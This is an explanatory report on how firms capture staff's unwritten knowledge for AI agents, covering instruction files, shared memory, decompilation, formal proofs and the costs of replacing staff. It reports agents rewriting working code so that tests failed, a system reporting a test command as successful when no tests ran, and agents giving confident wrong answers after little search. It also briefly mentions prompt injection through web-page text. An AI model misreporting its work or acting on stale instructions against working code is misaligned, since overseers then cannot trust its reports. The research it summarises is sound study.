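| Gloaguen and colleagues, 300 tasks | File by a language model | −0.5%, could be chance |
| Khatri, up to 17 tasks | File by the project's developers | About +2 points for one agent and −2 for the other, could be chance |
| *SkillsBench*, 87 tasks | Curated skills | +18.2 to +24.8 points |
| *SkillsBench*, 87 tasks | Skills the agents wrote themselves | −8.1 to −11.5 points |

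Gloaguen and colleagues also found that the files raised the cost of running the agents by more than 20% on average, because the agents followed the instructions in them and did more testing and searching. The effect on cost may depend on the setting. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on 124 proposed code changes in which agents with an instruction file finished faster and produced less text.

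Khatri looked at the tasks that agents had narrowly failed and found that no fact in a file would have prevented the failures. In one, the agent built the right feature but introduced a bug, and in another, it found the rule in the code but applied it wrongly. His test was too small to be conclusive, since it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect. But Gloaguen and colleagues' larger test gives the same impression, and the benefit of such files is probably small for ordinary work on public code.

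These null results are much weaker evidence about a company's own systems. Bakal notes that public projects are, by convention, fairly self-explanatory and that models have trained on large amounts of public code, whereas a firm's reasons and habits appear in neither the public projects nor the training data. Khatri leaves open whether a file would help if it contained a fact the agent provably could not infer.

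The file for one of his projects warned that running the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes, something a newcomer would learn by sitting through it. With the warning, one of the two agents ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished in nearly a quarter less time. This evidence comes from only a handful of tasks, and the warning didn't change how often the agent succeeded.

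Whether recorded information is correct can also strongly affect the choices agents make. Mehtiyev and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents chose between a better and a worse way of writing a piece of code. They chose the better way every time when a written standard recommended it, 33% of the time when there was no standard, and never when the standard recommended the worse way.

The gap between curated and self-written skills in *SkillsBench* has a similar explanation. An agent that writes its own instructions before starting can include only what it already knew, along with its mistakes. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), which covers investment management, agents loaded their self-written skills in nearly every attempt but rarely became more accurate. A company would probably gain less from its own library than agents gained from curated skills in these tests, because a benchmark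 can match each skill to a task.

### Memory collected during work

Interviews and instruction files both require someone to set aside time. The German software company SAP has tried to collect knowledge as a by-product of programming. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026) describes the system, which some SAP teams use.

At SAP, a coding assistant keeps notes on what it learns while working with a developer. When it finishes a task, a small program compares the notes with an earlier copy and asks the developer for permission to send the changes. A central system then rewrites each contribution as questions and answers, looks for passwords and personal data, and discards duplicates. Other developers' assistants can search the results. By July 22, 2026, the system had processed 900 contributions, and 483 of them had produced a total of 1,144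 stored memories. The other 417 produced none, mostly because they repeated something already stored, judging by the cases developers had reviewed. SAP was still evaluating whether the memories help anyone do better work.

The most serious weakness is that the central system did not do the original task and can't tell whether an answer is right. It relies partly on votes from the people and agents who use a memory. One part of each memory's trust score is

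B = (vR + mC) / (v + m)

In this formula, v is the number of votes, R is the share that are positive, C is the score a memory starts from, and m is how many votes that starting score is worth. If C is 0.5 and m is 10, a wrong memory whose first three users all vote against it still has a B of 5/13, or 0.38. The formula prevents a few early votes from ranking a good memory too low, but it also keeps a bad one in use for longer. Users must also remember to vote, and most of them are busy with another task.

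The system also has access only to what the assistant writes in its notes. If Marta solves a problem by phoning finance, the assistant may record that the payments went out late but not mention the call.

### Training a model on the best performers

A firm can also let a model learn from records of good work instead of having staff explain what they know. The best evidence on this comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied the customer-support staff of a large business software company. The company's AI tool had learned from past support chats, each labeled with its outcome and whether a top performer had handled it. During live chats, the tool suggested replies that the human support agents could use, edit or ignore.

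The company introduced the tool gradually, so the researchers could compare staff who had it with similar staff who did not yet. Their 2023 version, which covered 5,179 support staff, found that the tool raised the number of problems each person solved per hour by 14% on average, and by 34% among novices and low-skilled staff. People who had two months' experience and used the tool did about as well as people with more than six months' experience who worked without it. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on generative AI, notes that customers were also happier and fewer staff quit, but that the most skilled and experienced staff gained little.

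This pattern is consistent with the tool passing on the habits of the best staff. The text of the chats supports that reading, since weaker staff began to write more like stronger ones. During occasional outages, staff who had used the tool still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, especially if they had used it longer or followed its suggestions closely. So part of the gain came from what staff had learned, which is more encouraging than the programming experiment in which novices learned less with an assistant.

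*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found signs that AI can disrupt how the best human agents work. If the tool steers them toward the average of what worked in the past, the company may also have fewer new methods to learn from.

Few jobs leave records as good as those from customer support. A support chat contains both the customer's problem and the whole response in text. The company also knows how long each chat took and whether it solved the problem, and it has a very large number of chats, so a model can learn what separates good answers from bad ones. For the payments program, the log shows only that a run started at 3:04 instead of 1:00 on four nights a year. It doesn't show the phone call or what would have happened if the run had started at 1:00, and nobody recorded whether the decision was a good one. The human support agents could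 also reject bad suggestions, whereas an AI agent working alone has to recognize for itself when an old answer doesn't fit.

### Why staff may hold back

All of these methods except training on existing records need the cooperation of staff, who may reasonably wonder what will happen to them once the firm has their knowledge. Song and colleagues told 31 participants that other professionals would reuse their material, and 30 of them agreed to share it (96.8%). They told another 30 participants that AI systems would reuse it, and 23 agreed (76.7%).

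Participants sharing knowledge with AI expected to lose more of the influence that came from their expertise than those sharing with people (4.1 against 3.1 on a seven-point scale). Five people in the AI group brought up being replaced, compared with one in the other group. About half of those sharing with people mentioned helping others as a reason, but only about a quarter of those sharing with AI did. The AI group cared more about getting credit and about being able to correct or withdraw what they had shared.

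The overall difference is based on seven refusals in one group and one in the other, so its size is uncertain. The participants were also doing a paid exercise, with no employer watching and no prospect of being laid off. Song and colleagues expect people in real workplaces to be more reluctant to share, or to have less choice about it. Of those who agreed to share, nearly nine in ten in both groups released their written work, but just under two-thirds released their conversations. Those who withheld conversations considered them too personal or too easy to misread. Losing those conversations is a problem for knowledge capture because people often mention exceptions in conversation that they would never put in a report.

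Staff can also hold back knowledge without openly refusing to share it. In 2012 the management scholar Catherine Connelly and colleagues defined knowledge hiding as deliberately withholding something a colleague has asked for, and found it to be widespread. People do it by giving a vague or partial answer, pretending not to know, or saying they aren't allowed to tell. An AI interviewer would have trouble telling a partial answer from a complete one. Later research that Sundaresan cites traces hiding to competition, a feeling of owning the knowledge, and hostile or abusive treatment. A company that tells Marta she will lose her job and then asks her to train an agent gives her at least the first two reasons to hide what she knows.

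Sundaresan suggests that people may contribute less to a central store because everyone can see and search what they put in. The evidence is mixed. Close monitoring reduced knowledge sharing in a study of military officers, but another study found more sharing where employers monitored staff to help them develop. SAP's engineers recommend storing contributors' names separately and never using contribution counts to judge performance.

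A trial now under way may show how far incentives can overcome the problem. In *Creating AI Coworkers*, Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026) registered an experiment in which a large consulting firm invites about 5,000 employees to create AI agents trained on their own knowledge. Half of the roughly 300 teams can earn recognition, better promotion prospects, and intellectual property that they can take with them if they leave. The portable intellectual property addresses a concern raised in *The enterprise agent portability problem is coming*, an opinion piece by the privacy manager Aaron Crimmins, that an agent keeps a worker's way of reasoning after the worker has gone, while the worker starts from scratch elsewhere. The July 2026 registration contains no results.

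### How much of each kind of knowledge the methods reach

Even staff who want to share what they know can't put all of it into words. The table shows how the four methods relate to Collins's relational, somatic and collective kinds of tacit knowledge.

| Method | Relational (could be told) | Somatic (bodily skill) | Collective (shared standards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI interview | Most of it, if the right question comes up | Very little | Examples, but not the sense of when they apply |
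| Instruction file or skill | What the author thinks to include, often without the reason | None | A few rules, fixed on the day of writing |
| Memory from work | What comes up while someone uses an assistant | None | Traces, such as repeated corrections |
| Training on good performers | Only what shows in the records | None from text | Some, where the records show how people reacted |

The last entry is the most interesting because Collins saw no way to make collective knowledge explicit. Calming an annoyed customer depends on a shared sense of what counts as polite or evasive, and the support tool seems to have passed on some of this without anyone stating it. The result is compatible with Collins's view because the tool didn't make the knowledge explicit, but it weakens the conclusion that a firm can get at such knowledge only by having people spend time together. However, the company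 needed far more scored conversations than a small team produces.

### Why records go stale

A record describes the work as it was when someone made it. While Marta runs the program, she hears about changes and adjusts without thinking of it as an update, but her note stays the same. Suppose a company records 200 facts from its staff and each has a 10% chance per year of becoming false. After five years, about 59% still hold (0.9^5), so about 82 are wrong, and the file doesn't show which ones.

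Such records, including instruction files for AI agents, often get little upkeep. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 441 company code repositories in which developers had never changed 73.8% of the AI configuration files after first saving them. Of the 356 public repositories in another sample, 23% had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed. But the research that counted missing reasons also found that developers had edited four in five sets of instructions at least once.

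Agents make the problem of outdated instructions worse because they tend to follow them. Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. Two widely used agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, added a feature to each project. They followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those runs. The outdated wiki behind one of Amazon's outages may have misled Amazon's agent in a similar way.

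Xu and Wu attribute this to the file reaching the model as an instruction and the code reaching it as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text hidden on a web page can't take control of an agent. The same training leads models to give a false statement in the file more weight than the code. When the researchers added one sentence telling the agents to follow the existing code wherever it conflicted with the documentation, 91.4% of choices followed the code and every project passed its tests. That sentence would mislead agents if a team had written a new rule but hadn't yet changed its code to match, a case the experiment didn't include.

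Errors in a record can also last because agents can finish the work despite them. Mehtiyev and colleagues took three real instructions that had gone out of date and had agents fix bugs with the old version, a corrected one, or none, in 732 runs. One instruction gave a test command for a folder that had since moved. Agents used the old command in 78 of 80 runs. For one of the two models, the first check of the repair ran no tests in 19 of 40 runs, yet the system often reported that the command had succeeded. The same model needed about two extra steps per run, a third more than with the corrected command. The agents fixed nearly every bug in all three conditions but never corrected the instruction file, so the next agent would meet the same error.

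Some teams have begun to automate the upkeep. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a large software project in which outdated documents had led agents at least twice to write code that conflicted with recent changes. Its developer added a program that warns the agent when code has changed and the matching document hasn't. The program can check this because the code and the document are both on the computer. If finance changed its closing schedule and the payments code stayed the same, the program would give no warning. But if the record included the reason for the delay as well as the start time, an agent that can read when finance posts its corrections could notice that the recorded reason no longer matches the schedule.

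## Working out unwritten knowledge from code and records

A firm can correct its records only while it has someone who notices the errors. After the staff have gone, agents might still work out what they knew from the remaining code, logs, support tickets and recorded calls. Naur held that nobody could rebuild the theory behind a program from its documentation alone, but he was thinking of people who read code line by line. An agent can read a whole system in minutes and run thousands of experiments on it. If agents can recover most of what a retired engineer knew, departures will harm firms less than past evidence suggests.

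### Rebuilding lost source code

The clearest demonstration comes from video games. Game companies usually release only the machine code, the instructions that a processor runs, and keep the source code their programmers wrote. Hobbyists who want to study or modify an old game have to rebuild the source code, a process they call decompilation. In the strictest version, "matching" decompilation, the rebuilt code must compile into exactly the same machine code as the original. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that this used to take several people years for a game of moderate size. In October 2026 the administrator of decomp.dev, a site that tracked such projects, announced its closure because recent models such as GPT-6 Astra had made the work trivially easy.

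In the bank example, the agent could not see inside a small program whose source code the bank had lost years earlier. The game projects suggest that, with more time, it could have rebuilt that source code from the machine code.

Games suit agents because they can check their work against the original and keep trying until every instruction matches. Results are worse when nobody requires a match. The site's administrator complained that people had raced to release "half-baked, barely-functional" versions of games that others were still decompiling. Even a perfect match doesn't recover everything the programmers wrote, because compilers discard comments and usually variable names. The agent has to make up new names, and it can recover how high a character jumps but not why the designers chose that height.

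Companies also use AI on their own old code. Morgan Stanley told the Wall Street Journal in June 2025 that an in-house tool had turned nine million lines of old code into plain-English descriptions since January, saving its developers about 280,000 hours. That is about an hour for every 32 lines. The estimate is the bank's own, but the models it used were much weaker than today's.

When a company uses an AI agent to translate an old COBOL program into a newer language, it can check the translation through differential testing, which means running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. Suppose the old program charges a fee of 0.35%. On a payment of €1,250, the exact fee is €4.375. COBOL drops the extra digit unless the programmer specifies rounding, so the old program charges €4.37. If the agent's translation rounds, it charges €4.38. The two versions would charge different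 fees on about half of all payments, so a test with a few hundred payments would reveal the difference, and the agent could correct it without anyone telling it how COBOL treats fractions.

### Proofs in place of memory

Differential testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. Formal verification produces a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. Such proofs can partly replace employees' memory. If a company has proved that its payments program never pays the same invoice twice, the computer can recheck the proof after each change to the program. The check will fail if a change breaks the rule, even if everyone who remembered the rule has left.

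For decades, few firms had the resources to formally verify their software. Zhang et al. (2026) cite a figure of about 20 person-years of proof effort for seL4, the core of an operating system. seL4's developers report that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since they finished the main proof in 2009.

AI has greatly reduced the work such proofs take. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. According to the Russian technology news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026), software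 converted these tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB would make the programs fail. The proofs total about 180 million lines. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that the random tests had missed.

These libraries had authors and users, but Claude proved the properties from the compiled code, without needing anyone to remember how the libraries worked. Even a company with a poorly documented legacy system still has its compiled code.

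The guarantee applies only to 239 starting points within the libraries and to a model of one kind of processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). It doesn't cover errors that arise when several parts of a program run at once or when hardware misbehaves. Most importantly for a firm, a program that never crashes can still pay the wrong amount.

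To rule that out, someone has to state what the right amount is. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes writing the specification. They work for a company that sells verification, but Wayne (2026), an independent writer who teaches one of the main verification languages, makes a similar point in *What TLA+ can and can't check*. He writes that people can't verify a property until they have one to verify.

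Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) found in *Verified but Vacuous* that a program can pass an automatic proof check without being proved to do what was intended. They reproduced an earlier method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. On a set of simple coding tasks, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 1.9% of those had a proof tied to a separate specification, and 94.7% included no condition that the result had to meet. This is partly because the method's prompt did not ask for such conditions. But the researchers also built a system that ties every proof to a specification, and 11% to 15% of the programs it accepted still failed tests that the model had not seen.

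For example, a program might be meant to return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result not be negative, a program that always returns 0 meets it, and the checker accepts the proof.

A proof also depends on the software that runs the program working correctly. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes a compression program with a proof that unpacking a compressed file always gives back the original. Its author had a Claude agent try to break the program over a weekend with 105 million random tests. The agent found no memory errors in the proved code but did find a bug in the supporting software that runs it.

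Proofs have an advantage over the instruction files that agents read, because the next check fails if someone changes the code without updating the proof. But a proof can't detect a change outside the program. Suppose Marta's company asks an agent to prove that the payments program starts at one o'clock every night, as its documentation says. The proof would be valid, but it would make the mistaken start time look guaranteed to be right.

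### What a program does and why

The fee calculation shows a limit to what can be recovered from code. An agent can establish with near certainty that the old program drops fractions of a cent. But the program would be the same whether the programmer forgot to specify rounding or left it out because the bank had promised customers never to round against them, so the agent can't tell from the code which explanation is right.

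The reason the code doesn't round matters when someone wants to change it. If the programmer forgot, the bank can start rounding tomorrow, but if the bank promised not to round, the change would break that promise thousands of times a day. An agent could look through contracts, old emails and notes on earlier changes, and would probably find the promise if someone mentioned it there. Otherwise it can only suggest a likely reason, and the next reader may mistake a well-written guess in the new documentation for a fact.

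Outsiders may also rely on something the program does by accident. OpenNET reports that Anthropic's project included a new interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for part of the Python language. In the researchers' tests, its results matched those of the standard version on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. Such a difference would be harmless for most users, but a company replacing an old system would have to check whether any customer depended on the old behavior, and the code doesn't record how customers use it.

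Comparing outputs can also miss deliberate behavior, such as the bank program's two-second pause, which protected a machine at the clearing house. A version without the pause would produce an identical file, so differential testing would find nothing wrong unless someone had thought to measure the timing or include the clearing house's machine.

The payments program and the bank's program raise questions that differ a good deal in how much evidence they leave.

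| Question | Evidence an agent could use | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| How does the program treat fractions of a cent? | The code and test runs | A reliable answer |
| Can an unusual payment file crash it? | A proof about the compiled code | A reliable answer, within the conditions the proof covers |
| Why does it drop fractions? | Contracts, emails, notes on changes | An answer only if someone mentioned the reason |
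| What do the last four characters of a tax payment mean? | Thousands of old payments | The pattern, but perhaps not who depends on it |
| Why does it pause between batches? | Old error reports, if the bank kept any | Often only a guess |
| Why does Marta wait until three? | The run log and finance's posting times | Probably the right answer, if someone asks |

The last question is more answerable than it may seem. The program's log shows the four late starts a year, and the accounting system shows that finance posted corrections after midnight on the same nights. An agent with access to both could connect them, but it would first have to look into why those four nights were different.

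### What experienced developers knew that models missed

In a 2025 trial, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for years, randomly allowing or forbidding AI for each task. Rohde (2026) recounts in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that the developers took 19% longer with AI but thought it had sped them up. They kept fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions. They also reported that the models didn't use what developers knew about the project, such as which older versions a change still had to work with.

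The trial is now mainly of historical interest. In February 2026 METR published results from a second round with newer tools. Developers who took part in both rounds took an estimated 18% less time with AI in the second, though the margin of error ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many developers left out tasks they were unwilling to do without AI. Models have also improved a great deal since then.

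Even when AI makes a developer faster, she still supplies the missing knowledge, so neither trial shows what an agent could do without her. The first trial also could not separate the effect of tacit knowledge from other causes of the slowdown, such as time spent waiting for the model and correcting its work.

### Learning a codebase by rewriting it

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, tested more directly whether an agent lacks such knowledge and whether it can acquire it on its own. They gave agents 131 tasks from real software projects, mostly tools for building AI systems. Each task required writing one function, a self-contained piece of code, that passed the project's tests. An agent running the model DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 19.1% of the tasks.

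The researchers first suspected that the agent was failing to find the right code. They gave it the source code of everything the missing function depended on, and the success rate rose by about a fifth, to roughly 23%. They then had the agent explore the project and summarize what it had learned about that code. Adding the summaries raised the rate by about one more percentage point, a relative gain of 4.8%. So most failures had a cause other than the agent not having read the code.

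In one task, the agent had to write a function that sets up a search engine for documents. The function ran without errors and followed the patterns in the surrounding code, but it failed every test because it broke two conventions that nobody had written down.

- The project adds the same standard wording to every search query before turning it into the numbers it uses for comparison. It therefore has to add that wording to the stored documents too. The agent left it out, so queries and documents no longer lined up properly.
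- Other parts of the project look up which language model to use in a shared directory. The new function has to register its model there. The agent passed the model directly to the search engine, so the other parts silently used a default model instead.

The agent never looked for information about either convention, and Jiang and colleagues found no sign in its reasoning that it had noticed it was missing information. A new employee might also have missed this, but a colleague would have reviewed her work, and she would have remembered the correction next time.

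PRAXIS gives the agent a similar experience through practice in five steps.

1. It picks functions that are likely to be instructive. These contain the project's own business rules, or many other functions use them, or they use many others.
2. A language model writes a description of each function and a set of test inputs, which must run more than 80% of the function's lines. PRAXIS then hides the original code, and the agent writes its own version from the description.
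3. PRAXIS runs the agent's version and the original on the same inputs and shows the agent where the results differ. The agent has up to three rounds to remove the differences. If it can't, it gets to see the original.
4. The agent turns what it got wrong into short lessons. Each one states when it applies, what the rule is, which code it came from, and how confident the system is in it on a scale from 0 to 1.
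5. PRAXIS attaches the lessons to a map of which functions depend on which others, and copies a lesson to connected functions where it seems relevant.

When the agent later works on a real task, it receives the lessons without asking for them. Some arrive at the start. Others appear whenever it searches, reads or edits a function on the map, at the end of what that tool returns. PRAXIS delivers only lessons with a confidence of at least 0.7, which rises when several lessons agree. If two separate practice sessions produce the same lesson with confidences of 0.6 each, the combined figure is

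1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.84

which is enough for delivery. The formula treats the two as independent, although a model that misunderstands something once may well misunderstand it twice.

A lesson's confidence score also falls when a task that uses it fails. A lesson at 0.9 drops to 0.72 after one failure and to 0.58 after two, after which it is no longer used. PRAXIS can therefore retire outdated lessons without people's votes, which SAP's shared memory partly relies on. However, a good lesson's score can also fall because the agent failed for an unrelated reason.

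With PRAXIS, the agent completed 42 tasks (32.1%), compared with 36 (27.5%) for the best rival system, a relative gain of 16.7%. Without PRAXIS, the same agent completed only 25. When the researchers had the agent learn from reading the code instead of from practice, its completion rate fell back to 27.5%, so practice accounted for a good part of the improvement.

The benefit of PRAXIS varied greatly by model. It raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 16.0% to 42.7%, but Qwen3.6-Plus's only from 26.0% to 27.5%. On a second benchmark, of fixing bugs in scientific software, it raised the success rate from 27.2% to 31.2%. Even with PRAXIS, the agents failed more than half of the tasks on both benchmarks, although stronger models have come out since.

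Two engineers reviewed a sample of 75 lessons and classified about a third as business rules and most of the rest as conventions for using particular functions or handling errors. They rated the lessons' truthfulness at 4.3 out of 5 on average. In Collins's terms, the lessons are relational tacit knowledge, since a developer on the project could have explained them to anyone who asked.

PRAXIS can recover this much because the agent can compare its version's behavior with the original function's. When the two differ, the agent can usually work out which rule it broke. The comparison doesn't show the reason for the rule or anything people do outside the code. If Marta had programmed the quarter-end delay, an agent practicing on that function would discover that the program waits until three. Because she delays it by hand, the agent's version would match the original on every input without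 the delay.

### Finding facts that no document states

Much of a firm's unwritten knowledge concerns customers, contracts and habits. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can recover this knowledge from business records, using a benchmark built by their employer, Eon. The benchmark generates a fictional company with matching data in copies of common business applications. The company in the test sells financial technology and has 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls.

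They first asked 27 questions, such as what share of each class of customer had an urgent ticket open. The question or a company document stated every rule the agent needed. When agents could write and run their own code, the four strongest of six models answered 22 to 25 of the 27 correctly. Agents are already good at this kind of work, which resembles reading old systems.

The researchers then added eight questions that each depended on a hidden fact, one that no document states but other data supports. In one, the agent has to find the discount the company owes a customer, Dovewood Analytics, for poor service. The contract runs from September 19, 2023, to September 19, 2024, and its entry in the sales system lists the discount as 0%.

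That entry is wrong. On a recorded call on August 22, 2024, the salesperson Ana Dalewick promised the customer a discount that she said was "not in the contract paperwork yet." The discount was five percentage points for every month of the contract in which Dovewood had to open an urgent support ticket, up to 15, starting from the first such month. The agent has to find this promise among the customer's 23 calls and then apply it to the tickets.

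- Dovewood opened urgent tickets on December 6, 2023, and on March 1, May 31 and September 18, 2024, which fall in four different months.
- Four months at five points each would make 20%, so the limit of 15% applies.
- The discount starts in December 2023 and runs through September 2024, which is ten months.

An answer counted as correct only if the percentage, the starting month and the number of months were all right. The agents answered correctly in 10 of 36 attempts.

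Each of the six models ran in two programs, making twelve agents, and each agent tried all eight questions three times. The best agent, built on Claude Fable 5.1, got 18 of its 24 attempts right, and the best using GPT-6 Astra got 13. No agent using the other four models got more than 6. Running code had helped a lot with the stated rules but made no clear difference here.

How well the agents did depended on the form of the evidence.

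| Evidence for the hidden fact | Questions | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stated a rule on a recorded call | 4 | 54 of 144 |
| An old report shows results from which the agent can work out the method | 1 | 12 of 36 |
| One record names the system that the company relies on | 1 | 7 of 36 |
| Only dates show which of several records is the right one | 2 | 1 of 72 |

The last row includes a customer that received several renewal offers and signed one. Each offer gives the last day its price holds, and only one was still valid when the customer signed. The paper's abstract gives 84 attempts at these two questions, but its discussion gives 72, which is the correct total for twelve agents trying each question three times.

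The best agent answered all 18 of its attempts at the other six questions correctly, so its six failures were all on these two. The four strongest agents searched less on these questions than on any others, and always gave an answer. Gruenbaum and colleagues think that the agents found a plausible value in the first record they looked at and stopped. The same failure occurred in the search engine task, where the agent had no sign that it was missing something. It is hard for a manager to detect, because a quick and confident wrong answer looks like a correct answer to an easy question.

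These results give a rough idea of what agents could do in September 2026, and newer models may already do better. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, got 1 attempt right in the first program and 2 in the second, while GPT-6 Astra got 13 and 12. The test covered only one invented company, and nobody measured how well a person would do with the same records. A new employee might also pick the wrong renewal offer.

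The invented data may have made some questions easier than real ones. The remark on each call is the last thing anyone says, and nothing earlier leads up to it, so it may stand out. Real promises are often vaguer, and the salesperson may take them back in a later call.

The benchmark also includes only questions that the records can answer, because Gruenbaum and colleagues could grade answers automatically only if the systems held enough evidence for exactly one correct answer. An agent's score therefore measures how often it finds evidence that exists. It doesn't measure how many of a real firm's hidden facts left any evidence, which may vary a great deal between a sales team that records its calls and a payments team whose members sit next to each other.

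Gruenbaum and colleagues think the missing knowledge amounts to a handful of facts that an employee picks up in the first few weeks. They suggest giving agents a written list of these facts and measuring how much it helps, but they have not yet done so. For the renewal offers, one line stating that a signed contract always follows the offer valid on the day of signing might be enough.

Some facts, though, would get onto the list only if the firm asked the person who knew them. If Dalewick had promised the discount over lunch, the contract would still show 0%, and nothing in the company's systems would contradict it. The company would hear about the discount when Dovewood asked for it, and if Dalewick had left by then, the company would have only the customer's word.

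## How a firm can weigh the loss and limit it

Some of what staff know leaves no trace that an agent could find, so a firm that replaces them has to decide whether the savings are worth the loss. For one job, the yearly gain from giving the work to agents is

G = W − A − p(1 − c)L

- W is the wages and benefits the firm saves in a year.
- A is the yearly cost of the agents and of checking their work.
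- p is the chance that in a given year the firm will need something only the departed person knew.
- c is the share of that knowledge the firm has captured, counting each piece by how much harm its absence would do.
- L is the extra loss when the need arises and nobody has the knowledge.

Suppose Marta's company is considering giving all her work to agents. The figures are illustrative. She costs €120,000 a year, and the agents and the checking would cost €40,000, a saving of €80,000. About once every five years (p = 0.2), something happens that only she could sort out quickly. The company has captured half of what matters (c = 0.5), and without the rest such an event would cost an extra €700,000 in wrong payments, penalties and outside help. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × €700,000, or €70,000 a year, which reduces the gain to €10,000. A slightly higher p or lower c would reverse the decision.

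| p | c | Expected loss per year | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.5 | €70,000 | €10,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | €87,500 | −€7,500 |
| 0.20 | 0.4 | €84,000 | −€4,000 |
| 0.20 | 0.6 | €56,000 | €24,000 |

The company breaks even if it needs her knowledge once every 4.4 years, but it can't tell from its own history whether it needs it more or less often than that. If it has needed her knowledge twice in ten years, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from once in 28 years to more than once every two years.

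The captured share also shrinks as records go out of date. If c falls by a tenth each year, the company makes a loss in the third year even if p and L stay the same. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) compares staff and agents similarly, by cost plus a penalty for risk. In its model, once agents alone are the cheapest way to do a task, they stay the cheapest. That result assumes that the risk-adjusted cost of agents never rises and that switching costs almost nothing. But outdated records can raise the risk-adjusted cost of agents, and rehiring staff can make switching back expensive.

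### What it costs to reverse the decision

Rehiring is often expensive. *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026) reports a survey by SHL, the assessment company, of more than 2,000 adults in the US and UK. Of the workers who had lost a job to AI, 51% would want a substantial pay rise before returning and 42% would want guarantees of job security. Tilo doesn't report how many of the respondents had lost a job to AI. Gartner predicts that by 2029 employers will have rehired 30% of the people they replaced with AI, but it sells advice on workforce planning.

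Careerminds, a company that sells services for laid-off staff, surveyed 600 HR professionals in February 2026. Human Resources Director's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* reports that about a third of organizations with AI-led layoffs had refilled 25% to 50% of the roles, and another 36% had refilled more than half. According to The HR Digest, nearly a third of respondents said that rehiring had cost more than the layoffs had saved. People Matters reports that 52.1% had rehired within six months and 2.1% had waited more than a year.

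The last figure is less reassuring than it looks. The survey covered organizations that had made layoffs in the previous 12 months, so it could hardly capture firms that discover a knowledge gap in the third year after layoffs. Refilling a role also doesn't restore what its previous holder knew unless the same person returns.

Because reversal is costly, a firm may do better to wait even when the expected gain is positive. *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, a 1982 economics paper by McDonald and Siegel, showed that the rule "invest if benefits exceed costs" ignores the value of being able to decide later. The paper found that it can be best to wait until an irreversible project's benefits are twice its cost.

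Suppose Marta's company doesn't know whether p is 0.1 or 0.3 and considers them equally likely. Replacing her would gain the company €45,000 a year if p is 0.1 and lose it €25,000 a year if p is 0.3. The company could replace her now, or pay €25,000 for a year's trial in which the agent works beside her. Assume that either way it knows the true p after a year. The table covers five years, without discounting future money.

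| Choice | Year 1 | Years 2–5 if p = 0.1 | Years 2–5 if p = 0.3 | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace her now, no way back | €10,000 | €180,000 | −€100,000 | €50,000 |
| Replace her now, reversal costs €40,000 | €10,000 | €180,000 | −€40,000 | €80,000 |
| Trial first | −€25,000 | €180,000 | €0 | €65,000 |

The trial is the better choice if reversal would cost more than €70,000. If Marta asked for 15% more on her return, the raise alone would come to €72,000 over the four years. A year is too short to reveal how often rare faults occur, though the trial would show how often she had to correct the agent.

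*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm's decision to buy an AI system. In the model, a trial beats waiting when what the firm learns from it is worth more than the trial costs. Faster AI progress can be a reason to delay full deployment, because a system installed today may capture only part of later improvements. The result is theoretical, and Tewari is a technology investor. The model treats the installation cost as the irreversible part, but when a firm replaces staff, the departures may be harder to undo than the software.

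### Why firms underprice the loss

The firm sees W in the next month's payroll, but p(1 − c)L appears in no account until something fails. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) models this delay for a firm whose manager looks three years ahead. In the main scenario, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it starts to run short of senior staff. The loss reaches 1.5% of its work by 2035 and 9% by 2050. Its capacity for work that AI can't do falls much further, by 41% to 79% between 2035 and 2050, but this never shows in its output figures. Catrinescu did not have a measure of how fast AI absorbs tacit knowledge, so the dates are illustrations, not forecasts.

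Managers often change jobs before the loss appears. If p is 0.25, replacing Marta loses money on average, but the chance that nobody will need her knowledge in the first three years is 42% (0.75³). After those three years, her manager can report savings of €240,000 and may have been promoted. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes the general problem that people with strong incentives to improve what the firm measures will neglect what it doesn't.

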